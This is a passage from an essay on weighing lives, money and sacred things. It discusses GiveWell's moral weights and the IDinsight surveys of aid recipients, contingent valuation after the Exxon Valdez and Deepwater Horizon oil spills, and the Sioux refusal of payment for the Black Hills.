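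Ali, a night guard in Kilifi, shows how the two can come apart. He thought that $1,000 for a small business would move his family from rung 3 to rung 6, and that reducing his child's risk of dying would leave it on rung 3. "It's money that determines where on the ladder someone is", he explained. But when the interviewer described a poor family with a very sick child, he chose to save the child and not to give money to the rest of the family. (His own daughter had died the year before.)

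A funder could try to set its weights by well-being instead. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposes doing this with "well-being adjusted life-years" and applies the method to the same two outcomes, doubling consumption and preventing a young child's death. This avoids asking anyone to put a price on life. But the ladder only measures the well-being of people who are alive. A funder would still have to decide how much a child loses by dying at age two, and a welfare-focused target that gave this loss enough weight could favour saving the child too.

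### How GiveWell used the answers

IDinsight combined the two measures into central estimates of $65,906 for preventing the death of a child under five and $40,721 for anyone older. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences*, these estimates were 4.9 and 1.7 times the staff medians. Dividing the estimates by $286 gives moral weights of about 230 and 142.

In November 2019 GiveWell raised its weights for the two groups from 48 and 85 to 100 each. Each weight moved a little over a quarter of the way to the survey's figure, and GiveWell attributed part of the change to other arguments. It treated all deaths equally and used round numbers because it was so uncertain.

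The next year GiveWell asked roughly 70 of its largest donors how they would choose between saving people of different ages. It gave their answers 60% of the weight in a new set of values for each age. One staff member's earlier weights, which were close to the staff median, got 10%. The remaining 30% went to years of life lost, a standard measure of how much longer people would have lived. This measure partly stood in for the survey of aid recipients, whose results by age were too erratic to use. For instance, people seemed to value seven- and eight-year-olds much more than six- or nine-year-olds. The new weights for preventing a death from malaria were 116.9 for a child under five and 83.1 for anyone older.

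GiveWell did not ask donors how to weigh lives against income. It kept the average of the two weights at 100, so the survey still influenced that trade-off.

GiveWell relied on donors mostly for practical reasons. Donors could answer detailed questions about newborns and stillbirths, asking them was quick, and GiveWell wanted them to know what they were getting for their money. It admitted that donors knew little about recipients' lives and that the vast majority of those it asked were men. GiveWell didn't "really trust the results" of the survey of aid recipients. It said the people who held out past $10 million might be expressing a true preference, but found this "not helpful for resource allocation".

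IDinsight's view that GiveWell's approach might make it one of the world's most democratic private foundations seems generous. Recipients' views on age entered the 2020 weights only through a substitute that shared 30% of the total, and GiveWell said the 2019 change had no major effect on how it divided money among charities that year. Still, the weight on a young child's life doubled after recipients were asked. GiveWell now gives saving a five-year-old a weight of 134, and says in a blog post that it is still not satisfied with its approach.

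### The 2025 pilots

In January 2025 GiveWell granted IDinsight $299,083 to study aid recipients' preferences again, as described in *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. About a tenth was for reviewing studies that infer people's values from their behavior, and the rest was for testing new survey methods. GiveWell thought it 70% likely that it would then fund a full survey. It valued preventing a young child's death 116 times as much as doubling consumption for a year, and saw only a 15% chance that a full survey would change that ratio by more than half.

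IDinsight ran the pilots in Kenya and India between March and June 2025 to find out whether people would answer differently if they took the choices more seriously. Some respondents had to explain the question back to the surveyor, or say how certain they were. Others had extra time to think, or heard a script meant to bring their answers closer to how they would act. IDinsight also tried the "Bayesian truth serum", which rewards people for answers that prove more common than others predicted.

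IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that none of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019. In Kenya, about a quarter of respondents still said that no number of cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child. The Kenyan share was also about a quarter in 2019, so this isn't a fall from the earlier figure of 38%. The refusals therefore don't seem to come from haste or inattention, though the pilots were small.

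The pilots also covered anaemia and family planning. Many people would not accept any amount of cash in place of a programme that reduced anaemia in children. Nearly everyone refused cash when the alternative was access to contraception for a young woman who was not yet pregnant. No life was directly at stake in that choice, so the sanctity of life is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps people think a woman should not have to go without contraception. Or perhaps being asked to take something important away from someone in exchange for money for others leads people to refuse, whatever the thing is.

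IDinsight recommends returning to the 2019 questions about what people would pay. According to IDinsight, GiveWell is preparing to collect more data in this way and will also look at people's real-life choices. These methods should produce more usable numbers. But they measure what people want for themselves and their own children, so GiveWell would learn less about what people value for their communities.

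### Whose views about a neighbour's life

A villager's opinion about which neighbours to save is what Dworkin called an external preference, one about what other people get. His objection to counting such preferences applies well to the results on age. People aged 40 and over would pay 86% as much as younger adults to reduce their own risk of dying, so they evidently think their lives are worth saving. A charity that followed the community choices instead would do less for an old woman because her neighbours think she matters less. Many of those neighbours are no longer young, since the average respondent was 40, and Attah included people in their fifties among those close to the grave. This makes the preference look less like prejudice, but an older woman who disagrees would still get less help.

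But the objection gives no reason to prefer donors' views, because their views about whom to save in a Ghanaian village are external preferences too. Donors are entitled to decide whether to give their money, and a charity that ignored them might soon have less to spend, but neither fact makes them good judges of what matters most to the people they are helping.

Recipients have two advantages over donors in choosing between lives and cash. They know much more about what $1,000 does for a household and what happens to a family after a death. GiveWell accepts that such knowledge probably matters more for comparing health with income than for comparing lives at different ages. Recipients also have to live with the choice. If a village prefers malaria prevention, its own families go without the cash, while a donor with the same preference loses nothing. Letting the village choose is close to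 Sobel's idea of letting people decide how to use a fixed share. Scanlon's worry about the monument hardly arises, since survival and having enough to eat are both urgent needs.

But spending for a whole village means choosing for people who may disagree. Given $10,000 for his village, Attah would have spent it all on mosquito nets, and Ali would have given it all out in cash. Either way, some people will get help they would not have chosen. That is a reason to consider how much each side stands to lose, and perhaps to fund some of both, but it does not justify letting donors decide.

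When comparing ages, it seems fairer to use what people would pay to protect themselves and their own children than what they would choose for their neighbours. A two-year-old can't say how much she wants to live, so an adult has to answer for her. In the survey, parents and carers were willing to pay about 1.2 times as much to protect a child under five as adults were to protect themselves. GiveWell could use that figure without asking anyone whether old people are a burden.

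## Paying to protect wild places one will never visit

IDinsight used a method called contingent valuation when it asked poor Kenyans and Ghanaians what they would pay for an imaginary medicine. The name reflects the fact that the sums people give are contingent on the situation the survey describes. Economists know the method mainly from the study of nature. In the United States, governments have used it to put a dollar value on the harm an oil spill does to people who will never go near the damaged coast.

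### Krutilla and existence value

To persuade economists, conservationists once had to show that nature was useful. Banzhaf (2017) quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote that "the evidence had to be economic in order to be valid". Leopold was describing early campaigners for songbirds, who claimed on shaky evidence that insects would eat us up if the birds disappeared.

The economist John Krutilla changed which preferences counted as economic with "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967). He argued that technology had made it less urgent to save raw materials for future generations, and that the central problem was now preserving unspoiled places. He observed that some people are glad to know wilderness remains even though they would hate to be in it. If they would give something up to keep a valley from being dammed, their preference is as economic as other people's wish for electricity,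 because the valley can't be both dammed and left wild.

Economists now use the term "existence value" for what people would pay for something to exist even if they never use or see it. Many of the studies use the terms "non-use" or "passive-use" value, which can also include the wish to leave a place to one's descendants. Existence value is the closest thing economics has to a price on what Dworkin called impersonal preferences.

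Krutilla described the preservation of such places as part of people's real income, which, like the inclusive account of welfare, treats their love of a canyon as a benefit to themselves. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann, economists who write about environmental valuation, trace the theory to Krutilla and call it "definitional egoism", Sen's phrase. An economist who followed Krutilla would protect the forest in the two-person example if both people would pay enough to keep it.

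### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The economist Jerry Hausman and two colleagues later estimated that the recreation lost there was worth only about $4 million. But a federal court ruled in 1989 that polluters could owe damages for lost existence value too. Alaska was preparing to sue Exxon, so it paid for a survey to measure that loss.

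Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent 18 months designing the survey, which they describe in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers then visited a random sample of homes across the country and questioned 1,043 people, a response rate of 75%. They spent nearly half of each interview, which lasted about 40 minutes, explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. They told respondents that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that it threatened no species with extinction, and that scientists expected bird numbers to recover within three to five years. They showed maps and photographs, but no pictures of oiled birds.

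Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years and contain any oil spilled in an accident. The oil companies and every household would pay a one-time tax towards it. The interviewer named a sum for the household, chosen at random from $10, $30, $60 and $120, and asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan at that price. To make it easy to say no, the interviewer first read out reasons other people had given for voting against it.

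At a price of $10, 67% of respondents voted for the plan, compared with 34% at $120. A second question offered a higher price to those who had voted for the plan and a lower one to everyone else. From the answers to both questions, Carson and colleagues estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Multiplying this by the roughly 91 million English-speaking households gave a national total of $2.8 billion.

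They chose the median because it was a cautious figure. The mean was at least $53.60, which would have made the total $4.87 billion, and under one of their statistical models it was $79, for a total of $7.19 billion. They also counted "don't know" as a vote against. Less obviously, they were cautious in asking what people would pay to prevent a spill. The public already owned the Sound, so in theory they should have asked how much money people would accept to put up with a spill, and the answer would have been at least as high. But respondents tend to find that question implausible because they don't think the Sound is theirs to sell.

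Exxon settled the governments' lawsuits for $1 billion, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent responding to the spill and restoring the area. Accounts differ on whether the survey influenced the settlement. The Coast Guard later introduced a programme much like the one in the survey, and once, when a tanker with steering trouble was about 100 feet from the rocks, an escort ship pushed it clear.

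### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 released 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) led the government's assessment of the damage. A survey for the assessment, published in *Science* in 2017, took more than three years to develop. Between October 2013 and July 2014, interviewers spoke to 3,656 adults in their homes across the contiguous United States, with a response rate of 48%.

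Respondents heard that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the country paid for a programme that would completely prevent the harm. They then voted for or against the programme, which would cost their household a one-time tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435. The Department of Commerce had told them by letter that the study mattered for policy. The designers reasoned that people do best to answer truthfully if they think their vote might affect the decision and that they would have to pay.

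About half the sample heard of a smaller set of injuries, which consisted of oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others heard of all these and also of harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. These were the percentages voting for the programme:

| Tax | Smaller set of injuries | Larger set of injuries |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2 | 57.7 |
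| $65 | 43.5 | 48.8 |
| $135 | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| $265 | 28.3 | 34.6 |
| $435 | 24.2 | 28.1 |

The votes set a minimum for the average amount households would pay, though they don't show the most that anyone would pay. For the larger set of injuries, 28.1% would pay at least $435, which contributes $122 to the average. Another 6.5% would pay at least $265 but not $435, which adds $17. Doing the same for the lower amounts brings the average to about $152, close to the published estimate of $153. Across 112.6 million households, the published estimate comes to $17.2 billion. The estimate for the smaller set is $136 per household.

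About four-fifths of the $153 comes from people who accepted the highest tax. The true average could be higher, since some of them might have paid more than $435. But the typical household would have paid much less, between $15 and $65. The total also includes the lost recreation trips, so it isn't purely existence value.

BP settled in April 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources. How the parties reached these figures is confidential.

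### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Exxon had reason to dispute contingent valuation and sponsored a conference volume that criticised it. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges et al., 2010) describes the most famous evidence against the method, an experiment first reported in the early 1990s. The researchers asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Some heard that the plan would save 2,000 birds a year, some 20,000 and some 200,000. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. If these sums measured the value of the birds, a bird in the first group would be worth about 90 times as much as one in the third.

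In 1992, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch reported that people would pay about as much for one small part of a package of public services as other people would pay for the whole package. They proposed that respondents were buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause, and that a small cause could provide this about as well as a large one.

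If people's answers to these surveys reflect a glow of satisfaction, the surveys measure a benefit to the respondents instead of their concern for the birds. Respondents could get that satisfaction from another cause even if the birds died, whereas someone who cares about the birds themselves wants more of them to live. Bishop (2018) notes that economists still disagree about how to define this "warm glow", whether to include it in economic values, and whether it makes contingent valuation invalid.

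NOAA asked a panel of social scientists, chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, to judge the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that such surveys could give useful information about lost existence value if they met strict conditions. Researchers should draw a proper random sample, get a high response rate and interview people in person. They should describe the programme accurately and ask respondents to vote yes or no on it at a stated price. They should also test the questionnaire beforehand, check that respondents understand and believe it, ask them why they voted as they did, and choose the more cautious design when in doubt. The panel thought a survey unreliable if its results varied too little with the scale of the damage.

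Defenders reply that the bird experiment was a poor test. The questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of all the birds in the region, from much less than 1% to about 2%, and respondents may have reasonably concluded that the difference was small.

The Exxon Valdez survey was done before the panel set its conditions, but it met most of them. Carson and colleagues didn't ask different people about spills of different sizes, so their evidence on scale is indirect. They found that respondents who expected more damage without the escort ships would pay more, and those who thought the ships wouldn't work would pay much less. Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical results. This shows that the answers weren't arbitrary, though people paying for the pleasure of giving might answer just as consistently.

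In the Deepwater Horizon survey, which directly tested whether people would pay more to prevent more damage, support was higher for preventing the larger set of injuries at every level of tax. But adding dolphins, turtles and corals to the list raised the average amount people would pay only from $136 to $153, about an eighth, and the $17 difference is a little less than twice its standard error. Economic theory doesn't predict how large the increase should be. People might care most about preventing the first part of a disaster, which would explain a small increase.

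Some critics therefore want a stricter test, in which the amounts people would pay for each part of a programme, given that they already have the earlier parts, must add up to what they would pay for the whole. When Desvousges and two other economists tried this in 2015, the amounts for the parts added up to much more than the amount for the whole. So well-designed surveys seem to show that people consider a bigger disaster worse, but it would be unwise to rely on them to measure how much worse.

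### Payments made out of concern for other people

Adding up all the answers may be a mistake even if every one is sincere. Some respondents who voted for the escort ships may have been thinking mainly of Alaskan fishing families. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) cites a survey in North Carolina in which people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone. Whether a project seems worthwhile can therefore depend on how the analyst treats altruism.

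Bergstrom gives the example of Alice and Bob, who live together and keep separate budgets. They could rent a larger apartment with a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and, out of fondness, $50 for the other's. If they add up everything they would pay, the benefits are $300, which is more than the extra rent of $250, so they should move.

But if they split the rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and so loses $25. Each is also sorry about the other's loss. If Alice cares half as much about Bob's gains and losses as about her own, she is worse off by $25 plus $12.50, and so is he. The calculation went wrong because it included Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but left out her regret about his rent. For any extra rent *c*, each of them gains

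1.5 × (100 − *c*/2),

which is positive only if *c* is less than $200. They would reach the same answer by adding the two $100 payments and ignoring the rest.

Bergstrom proves a more general result for people who wish nobody ill and who care about others only through how well off those others consider themselves. If the amounts people would pay for their own benefit add up to more than a project's cost, the cost can be divided so that everyone is better off on their own account. Everyone will then be at least as happy with the result when they also consider each other. When Dworkin's official added up preferences, the result changed if some people received much more concern than others. That inequality doesn't matter here because the test is only whether everyone can gain.

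A project that fails this test may still be worthwhile. Suppose Alice is rich and so fond of Bob that she would gladly give him $100. A project that cost her $100 and was worth $90 to Bob would please them both, although it fails the test. But giving him the $100 would please them more. Bergstrom excludes such cases by assuming that moving money between people could not make everyone happier. He also makes the usual technical assumptions, roughly that each extra unit of a good is worth less to people than the last and costs at least as much to provide. Under these conditions, the test correctly shows whether to provide a little more or a little less of something, though everyone could still prefer a large project that fails it.

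The result doesn't cover people who care about a particular thing. Suppose Alice and Bob live by the sea and could have the coast cleaned for $250. Each would pay $100 to be able to swim there, and another $50 for the coast to be clean whether or not anyone swims. If they split the cost, each pays $125 for something worth $150 to them. The extra $50 doesn't come from concern for the other person's welfare, so it isn't offset by regret that the other person has to pay. An analyst who left it out would compare a benefit of $200 with a cost of $250 and reject a project that both want.

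People may also care about only one part of another person's life. *The Value of Human Life* argues that government agencies should count "safety-focused" altruism, in which Peter will pay to save Paul's life but is less concerned about what Paul has to pay. Bergstrom reports that, when altruism takes this form, the right measure of benefit lies between the private payments and the full amount. McConnell (1997), in *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?*, similarly finds that altruism's role in cost-benefit analysis depends on whether the altruist is paternalistic, meaning more concerned with what other people get than with how those people would value it.

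These motives are hard to tell apart in a survey, and Bergstrom considers existence value an especially difficult case. A respondent asked what she would pay for 10% more whooping cranes may think about what she would give if the cranes depended on her alone, or about the largest tax she would accept for herself and others like her. Bergstrom thinks the second is the right question, because the respondent then considers other people's costs as well as their benefits.

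In both oil-spill surveys, respondents voted on a tax that every household would pay. Anyone who voted for the escort ships out of concern for other people also had to consider those people's tax bills. General benevolence is therefore less likely to have inflated these totals than if the surveys had asked for donations.

### Consumers and citizens

The philosopher Mark Sagoff has a more basic objection. He thinks that people have preferences as consumers and judgments as citizens, and that asking them for a price treats their judgments as preferences. He once asked his students about Mineral King, a California valley where Disney planned a ski resort. Hardly any of them wanted to visit the valley as wilderness, and many would have enjoyed the resort, but nearly all opposed building it because they thought it was wrong.

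Sagoff also wrote about the Gettysburg battlefield, where restaurants and a trailer park stood on ground where soldiers had fought and died. A woman who thinks this dishonours the dead is making a claim about what is right. Others can agree or argue with her, but in Sagoff's view they can't learn whether she is right by asking how much she would pay. Dworkin similarly denied that the popularity of foreign aid could show that it is just.

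The Exxon Valdez survey supplies some evidence for Sagoff. About 18% of respondents said, before anyone asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should bear the whole cost of the escort ships. These people were expressing a view about justice, and they offered to pay much less than similar respondents who did not protest. Carson and colleagues estimate that the median would have been $37 without this effect. So the survey treated blaming Exxon as a sign of caring less about the coast. The aid recipients who refused to trade a child's life for any sum posed a similar problem.

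Economists reply that protecting a place has a cost whatever people's reasons for wanting it protected. A citizen who thinks the Sound should be safe from oil must still decide whether that matters more than what the money could do elsewhere. Support for the escort ships fell by half as the price rose from $10 to $120. According to Bergstrom, the economist Michael Hanemann holds that a valuation motivated by altruism is as legitimate as any other. People also ordinarily act as citizens when they vote on a tax. Carson and colleagues add that if damages ignored existence value, a company could harm places the public had chosen to protect and pay little or nothing for it.

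This seems a good defence of asking people what they would give up, but it doesn't show that their answers measure a benefit to them. A household that would pay $60 because it thinks protecting the Sound is right may simply be $60 poorer if the plan goes ahead. Sen calls acting for this kind of reason "commitment". A government can still use the $60 as a rough guide to how much the household cares, as long as it doesn't call the $60 a gain in welfare.

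Sagoff's distinction also affects how to combine people's answers. Richer respondents to the Exxon Valdez survey offered more, so adding up the money gives a rich household's view of what is right more influence than a poor household's, whereas citizens normally get one vote each. The Gulf programme was worth $153 per household by the economists' test, but only 38% voted for it at $135, so an equal tax of $153 would have lost the vote badly. At the Exxon Valdez survey's median of $30, voters would have been about evenly split, so the survey's total of $2.8 billion is roughly the most that a majority would have agreed to spend through an equal tax.

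Some writers look for a compromise. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann would use surveys to evaluate realistic policies, but not to put an abstract value on things people consider beyond price. They think this fits with a move towards deliberative methods, in which people discuss a decision before giving their views. *Existence Value, Welfare and Altruism (1994)* proposes redefining existence value, whereas many critics from outside economics want to abandon it.

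### Existence value in US federal guidance

American law uses existence value to set damages and to evaluate new regulations. NOAA's rules under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 let officials include it in damage claims for spills. The Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources* notes that the rules for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, explicitly recognise contingent valuation.

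The main guidance for regulations is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The 2003 version tells agencies that overlooking the value people place on things they will never use may seriously understate a rule's effects. It allows agencies to estimate that value with surveys if they take special care in designing them. It also makes much the same distinction as Bergstrom. Agencies needn't measure general concern for other people's welfare, because it adds equally to benefits and costs, but they should consider concern for particular things in both.

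The Biden administration replaced this version in November 2023. *Guidance Is Not Enough* reports that the Trump administration rescinded the replacement in January 2025, and an executive order that month called for the 2003 text to return. In April 2025 the office's director revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, a companion document on federal programmes, and restored the 1992 version (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). Cordes (2026) was still arguing for an update in February 2026, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. It is unclear whether the guidance on how agencies should treat existence value has changed this year.

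The 2025 changes may matter more for wild places through the discount rate, which determines how much less a future benefit counts than a present one. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 used a standard rate of 2% a year, and the 2003 version uses 3% and 7%. If people would pay $1 million a year to keep a forest in existence indefinitely, protecting it is worth $50 million today at 2%, $33 million at 3% and $14 million at 7%.

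## Refusing money for sacred land

The Sioux tribes consider the Black Hills of South Dakota theirs and refuse to sell them, whereas Americans who answer surveys about oil spills tend not to think the coast is theirs to sell. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the tribes for land that Congress took in 1877. The tribes have never accepted the money. With interest, it had grown to more than $2 billion by late 2024, according to Amelia Schafer, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT.

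### The treaty and the taking

The Sioux, or Oceti Sakowin, are a group of Lakota, Dakota and Nakota nations. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside a reservation that included the Black Hills for their "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation". The treaty barred any sale of this land unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed.

In 1874 an army expedition under George Custer confirmed that the hills held gold, and prospectors soon followed. Justice Harry Blackmun (1980) writes in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* that a government commission tried in 1875 to buy the hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. Tribal leaders, who knew about the gold, would not sell for less than $70 million, and the talks failed. By November President Grant had secretly decided that the army would stop keeping the prospectors out.

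War broke out in 1876. The army took the weapons and horses of the Sioux who surrendered, which left them dependent on government food. Congress then voted to stop paying for that food unless the Sioux gave up the hills. Only a tenth of the adult men signed the agreement, but Congress made it law in February 1877. A century later the Court of Claims, which heard claims against the federal government, wrote that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history.

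### How the courts arrived at the sum

The Sioux first sued in 1923. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the dispute was about interest. A federal commission had found that the hills were worth $17.1 million in 1877, and the Sioux were entitled to interest on that sum only if Congress's action counted as a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires just compensation.

The government replied that Congress had acted as the tribes' guardian. American law allowed Congress to manage tribal land for the tribes' benefit without owing them compensation. The government's lawyers wanted judges to assume that Congress had used this power whenever the judges could reasonably conclude that a law was meant "to promote the welfare of the tribe". They added that the government had spent at least $43 million on food for the Sioux since 1877.

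In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had called one such law "a mere change in the form of investment" of tribal property. If land matters only for the good it does its owners, that phrase fairly describes any exchange at full value, because the owners lose one source of welfare and gain another that is just as good.

Blackmun rejected the government's argument. He agreed with the Court of Claims that Congress had to make an honest effort to pay the Sioux what the hills were worth, and that it had not done so. The food was meant to keep the Sioux alive while they changed from hunting to the farming life Congress had chosen for them. He did not base his decision on the hills being irreplaceable.

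The Sioux were therefore due interest, which the Court of Claims had set at 5% a year. Over 103 years, simple interest at that rate on $17.1 million comes to about $88 million, which makes about $105 million with the original sum. The government's lawyer gave the U.S. Supreme Court much the same figures at the hearing. Compound interest at 5% would have brought the total to about $2.6 billion.

The Sioux won the case but did not get the land back. They had accepted for the purposes of the lawsuit that Congress had the power to break the treaty, and had asked only for compensation. On the Court's reasoning, if Congress had paid them $17.1 million in 1877, they would have had no claim, even though nine-tenths of the men had not signed.

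### What the tribes are asking for

In November 2024, tribal leaders and treaty councils met on the Standing Rock Reservation to discuss a draft bill, the He Sapa Restoration Act, named after the Lakota term for the Black Hills. Schafer reports that everyone present agreed the hills should never be sold. The bill would return federal land in the hills to the Oceti Sakowin. Private owners would keep their land, and the tribes would not give up any existing treaty claims. By June 2026, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota had voted in favour of developing such legislation, according to *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal* (Perez, 2026). The proposal is still an early draft.

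The tribes' supporters give several kinds of reason for wanting the land, some of them religious. Schafer writes that for many tribes the hills are the centre of the universe and the origin of their creation stories. NDN Collective's *All Nine South Dakota Tribes Pass Resolutions Supporting Developing Legislation*, a statement from an Indigenous-led campaign group, quotes the Oglala Lakota spiritual leader Richard Moves Camp on protecting "our sacred land for future generations". In the same statement Madonna Thunder Hawk, a Cheyenne River Sioux elder, appeals to justice, calling the land "rightfully and legally owed to us". She also gives affection as a reason, saying "We love our land". Russell Eagle Bear, a Sicangu Lakota elder, says that living with the land and caring for it is essential to his people's healing.

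Eagle Bear's reason is partly about welfare, as are two others in the statement, clean drinking water and jobs. The $2 billion could pay for a good deal of both, so it could give the tribes some of what they want.

It is less able to meet the rest, and religion, justice and attachment would not all be satisfied by the same thing either. Suppose the Sioux had freely sold the hills for $70 million in 1875, with three-quarters of the men signing. Their descendants might still grieve for a sacred place, but they could not complain of a broken treaty. Or suppose the government protected every ceremonial site but kept the title. That would answer many of the religious concerns and leave the injustice as it was. If it returned the title only after mines had ruined the hills, it would have honoured the treaty too late for anyone who loved the place. (Existence value captures little of this, since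 someone who only wants a place to exist need not mind who owns it.)

These differences matter in the tribes' own debates. Mark Tilsen, who works on the draft bill, told the 2024 meeting that its supporters had once favoured managing the hills jointly with the government, which they hoped would give them control "in all but name". Their elders said this was not enough. Philimon Two Eagle of the Sicangu Treaty Council opposed the bill because he expected Congress to rewrite it and believed that only a new treaty can change a treaty. He also thought true justice would mean that the settlers leave.

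People who want the land back can still welcome some benefits from it. Native News Online's *Native News Weekly* (2026) quotes Wayne Boyd, treasurer of the Rosebud Sioux Tribe, on an agreement that gives tribes a share in looking after Black Elk Wilderness, in the Black Hills. He calls the Black Hills "our most sacred lands" and welcomes the jobs, which the tribe gets by caring for the land rather than giving it up.

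The tribes evidently see nothing wrong in paying to recover a sacred place, although they will not take payment to give one up. Some of them bought back about 1,900 acres at Pe' Sla, a high meadow in the Black Hills. Colorado Politics' *Tribes sue to halt exploratory drilling in Black Hills* (2026) describes it as a place for ceremonies, prayer and youth camps, and reports that nine tribes sued in April 2026 to stop a company from drilling for graphite nearby. Protesters occupied the drilling sites, a judge ordered a 14-day pause, and the company left within days, according to Workers World's *Native Americans drive mining company off sacred land* (2026).

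### Peace deals with money added

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested whether offering people money for something sacred makes them more hostile than offering them nothing. They presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Every deal required the participants' own side to give up something that many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. The researchers counted an issue as sacred to a participant if that person would not give it up however great the benefits.

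Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. The first contained only the concession. The second added a material benefit. In Atran's later summaries of this research, such benefits include large amounts of money and guarantees of a life free of political violence. The third instead added a symbolic sacrifice, in which the other side gave up something it held sacred.

Among people who considered the issue sacred, adding the material benefit led to more anger and support for violence than the concession alone, while adding the symbolic sacrifice reduced both. The material benefit did not have this effect on people who did not consider the issue sacred.

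A mediator who looked only at welfare would have got this the wrong way round. Such a mediator would add the money, because it makes people better off, and might see no point in a sacrifice that gives them nothing they can use. (Some of these sacrifices may have had practical value too. If refugees renounce their right to return, for example, that settles a question that worries many Israelis.)

The experiment measured what people said about imaginary deals, so it doesn't show what they would do about real ones. It also doesn't show why the money made them angry. They may have thought sacred things should never have a price, or suspected a bribe.

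The anthropologist Scott Atran, one of the researchers, has since reported the same backfire in studies of Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. In a summary reprinted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he writes that the effect also occurs for causes that did not start out as religious, such as Iran's right to nuclear capability. Apparently a claim of justice can become sacred without religion. But this evidence comes mostly from Atran and his collaborators, so it is weaker than independent studies in as many countries would be.

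Related studies of Israelis give a more mixed picture. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* found that young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with meaning and justice than with practical gains. But *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found some support for the idea that telling people about the harm a conflict will do can change their minds. The evidence was clearest for non-religious Israelis who were told that the conflict threatened their democracy. Harm to democracy is not a material loss, so these people may have been weighing one value about the world against another.

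### Whether the refusal is a bargaining position

A sceptic can say that "not for sale" means "not at that price". In 1875 the Sioux leaders named a price of $70 million, nearly 12 times the government's offer and about four times what the commission later decided the hills had been worth. Refusing the award has cost the tribes less than it might seem, because the fund has grown from $105 million to $2 billion in 44 years, or about 7% a year. The draft bill would also leave the treaty claims open, so the tribes could recover federal land without giving up their claim to compensation.

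Some tribal members have favoured taking the money, including a group that went to court in 2009 to have it paid out.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues use the term "protected values" for values that people say they will not trade for anything. They found that people often relax these values when pressed with particular cases. For example, a woman who says that nobody may ever cut down an old forest might make an exception if a firebreak through it would save a town. If she would, her absolute rule was really a strong preference, and perhaps other people's are too.

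The 1875 price is weak evidence because the leaders were negotiating while prospectors were trespassing in the hills and the army was doing little to remove them. They may have expected to lose the land whatever they said. Asking for 12 times the offer can also be a way of refusing. Their descendants have been asking for land, not a larger award, so even if their refusal is a bargaining position, they are bargaining for the land, which is consistent with valuing it. The refusal has also deprived people of money they could have used, and many of them have died since 1980 without benefiting from the fund's growth.

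In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod respond to the psychological evidence by pointing out that studies such as Baron's often rely on American college students who volunteer, while their own surveys used random samples of people with a stake in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. A student who has never had to give up anything for a value may call it absolute, then reconsider as soon as someone raises a difficult case. A refugee who has lived by such a value for decades has probably faced the difficult cases already.

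This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't show that refugees or settlers would hold firm under the same questioning. Atran and Axelrod themselves suggest that reframing sacred values can help to resolve conflicts, which would be impossible if the values were completely rigid. A better reply is that relaxing a value is different from selling it. The woman who would allow a firebreak to save a town puts lives above trees, but she may still refuse a developer's money to cut them down. Similarly, people in the 2007 experiment who would not trade their sacred value for money became less hostile when the other side also gave up something sacred. Baron's finding is good evidence that people make exceptions to such values, but not that they would give them up for money.

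The disagreement within the tribes is harder to resolve. The claim to the hills belongs to the tribes collectively, so a member who needs money now can't take her part while the others hold out. Sobel's idea of giving each person a fixed share to use as she chooses doesn't work well here, because if paying one member counts as a sale, it gives up what the others want to keep.

In 2004, Congress dealt with a similar dispute by ordering the government to distribute an award to the Western Shoshone, originally $26.1 million, in equal shares to eligible members. This satisfied the members who wanted the money but overrode those who said their land had never been for sale. If the Sioux tribes keep refusing, the members who would prefer to be paid don't get the money. Which outcome is worse depends partly on how many people are on each side, how badly they need the money, and whether the payment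 ends the claim to the land.

### Why a larger offer can make things worse

In the earlier cases, an agent that aimed only at welfare went wrong by leaving out something people cared about. Here it can also insult them by trying to compensate them for what it left out.

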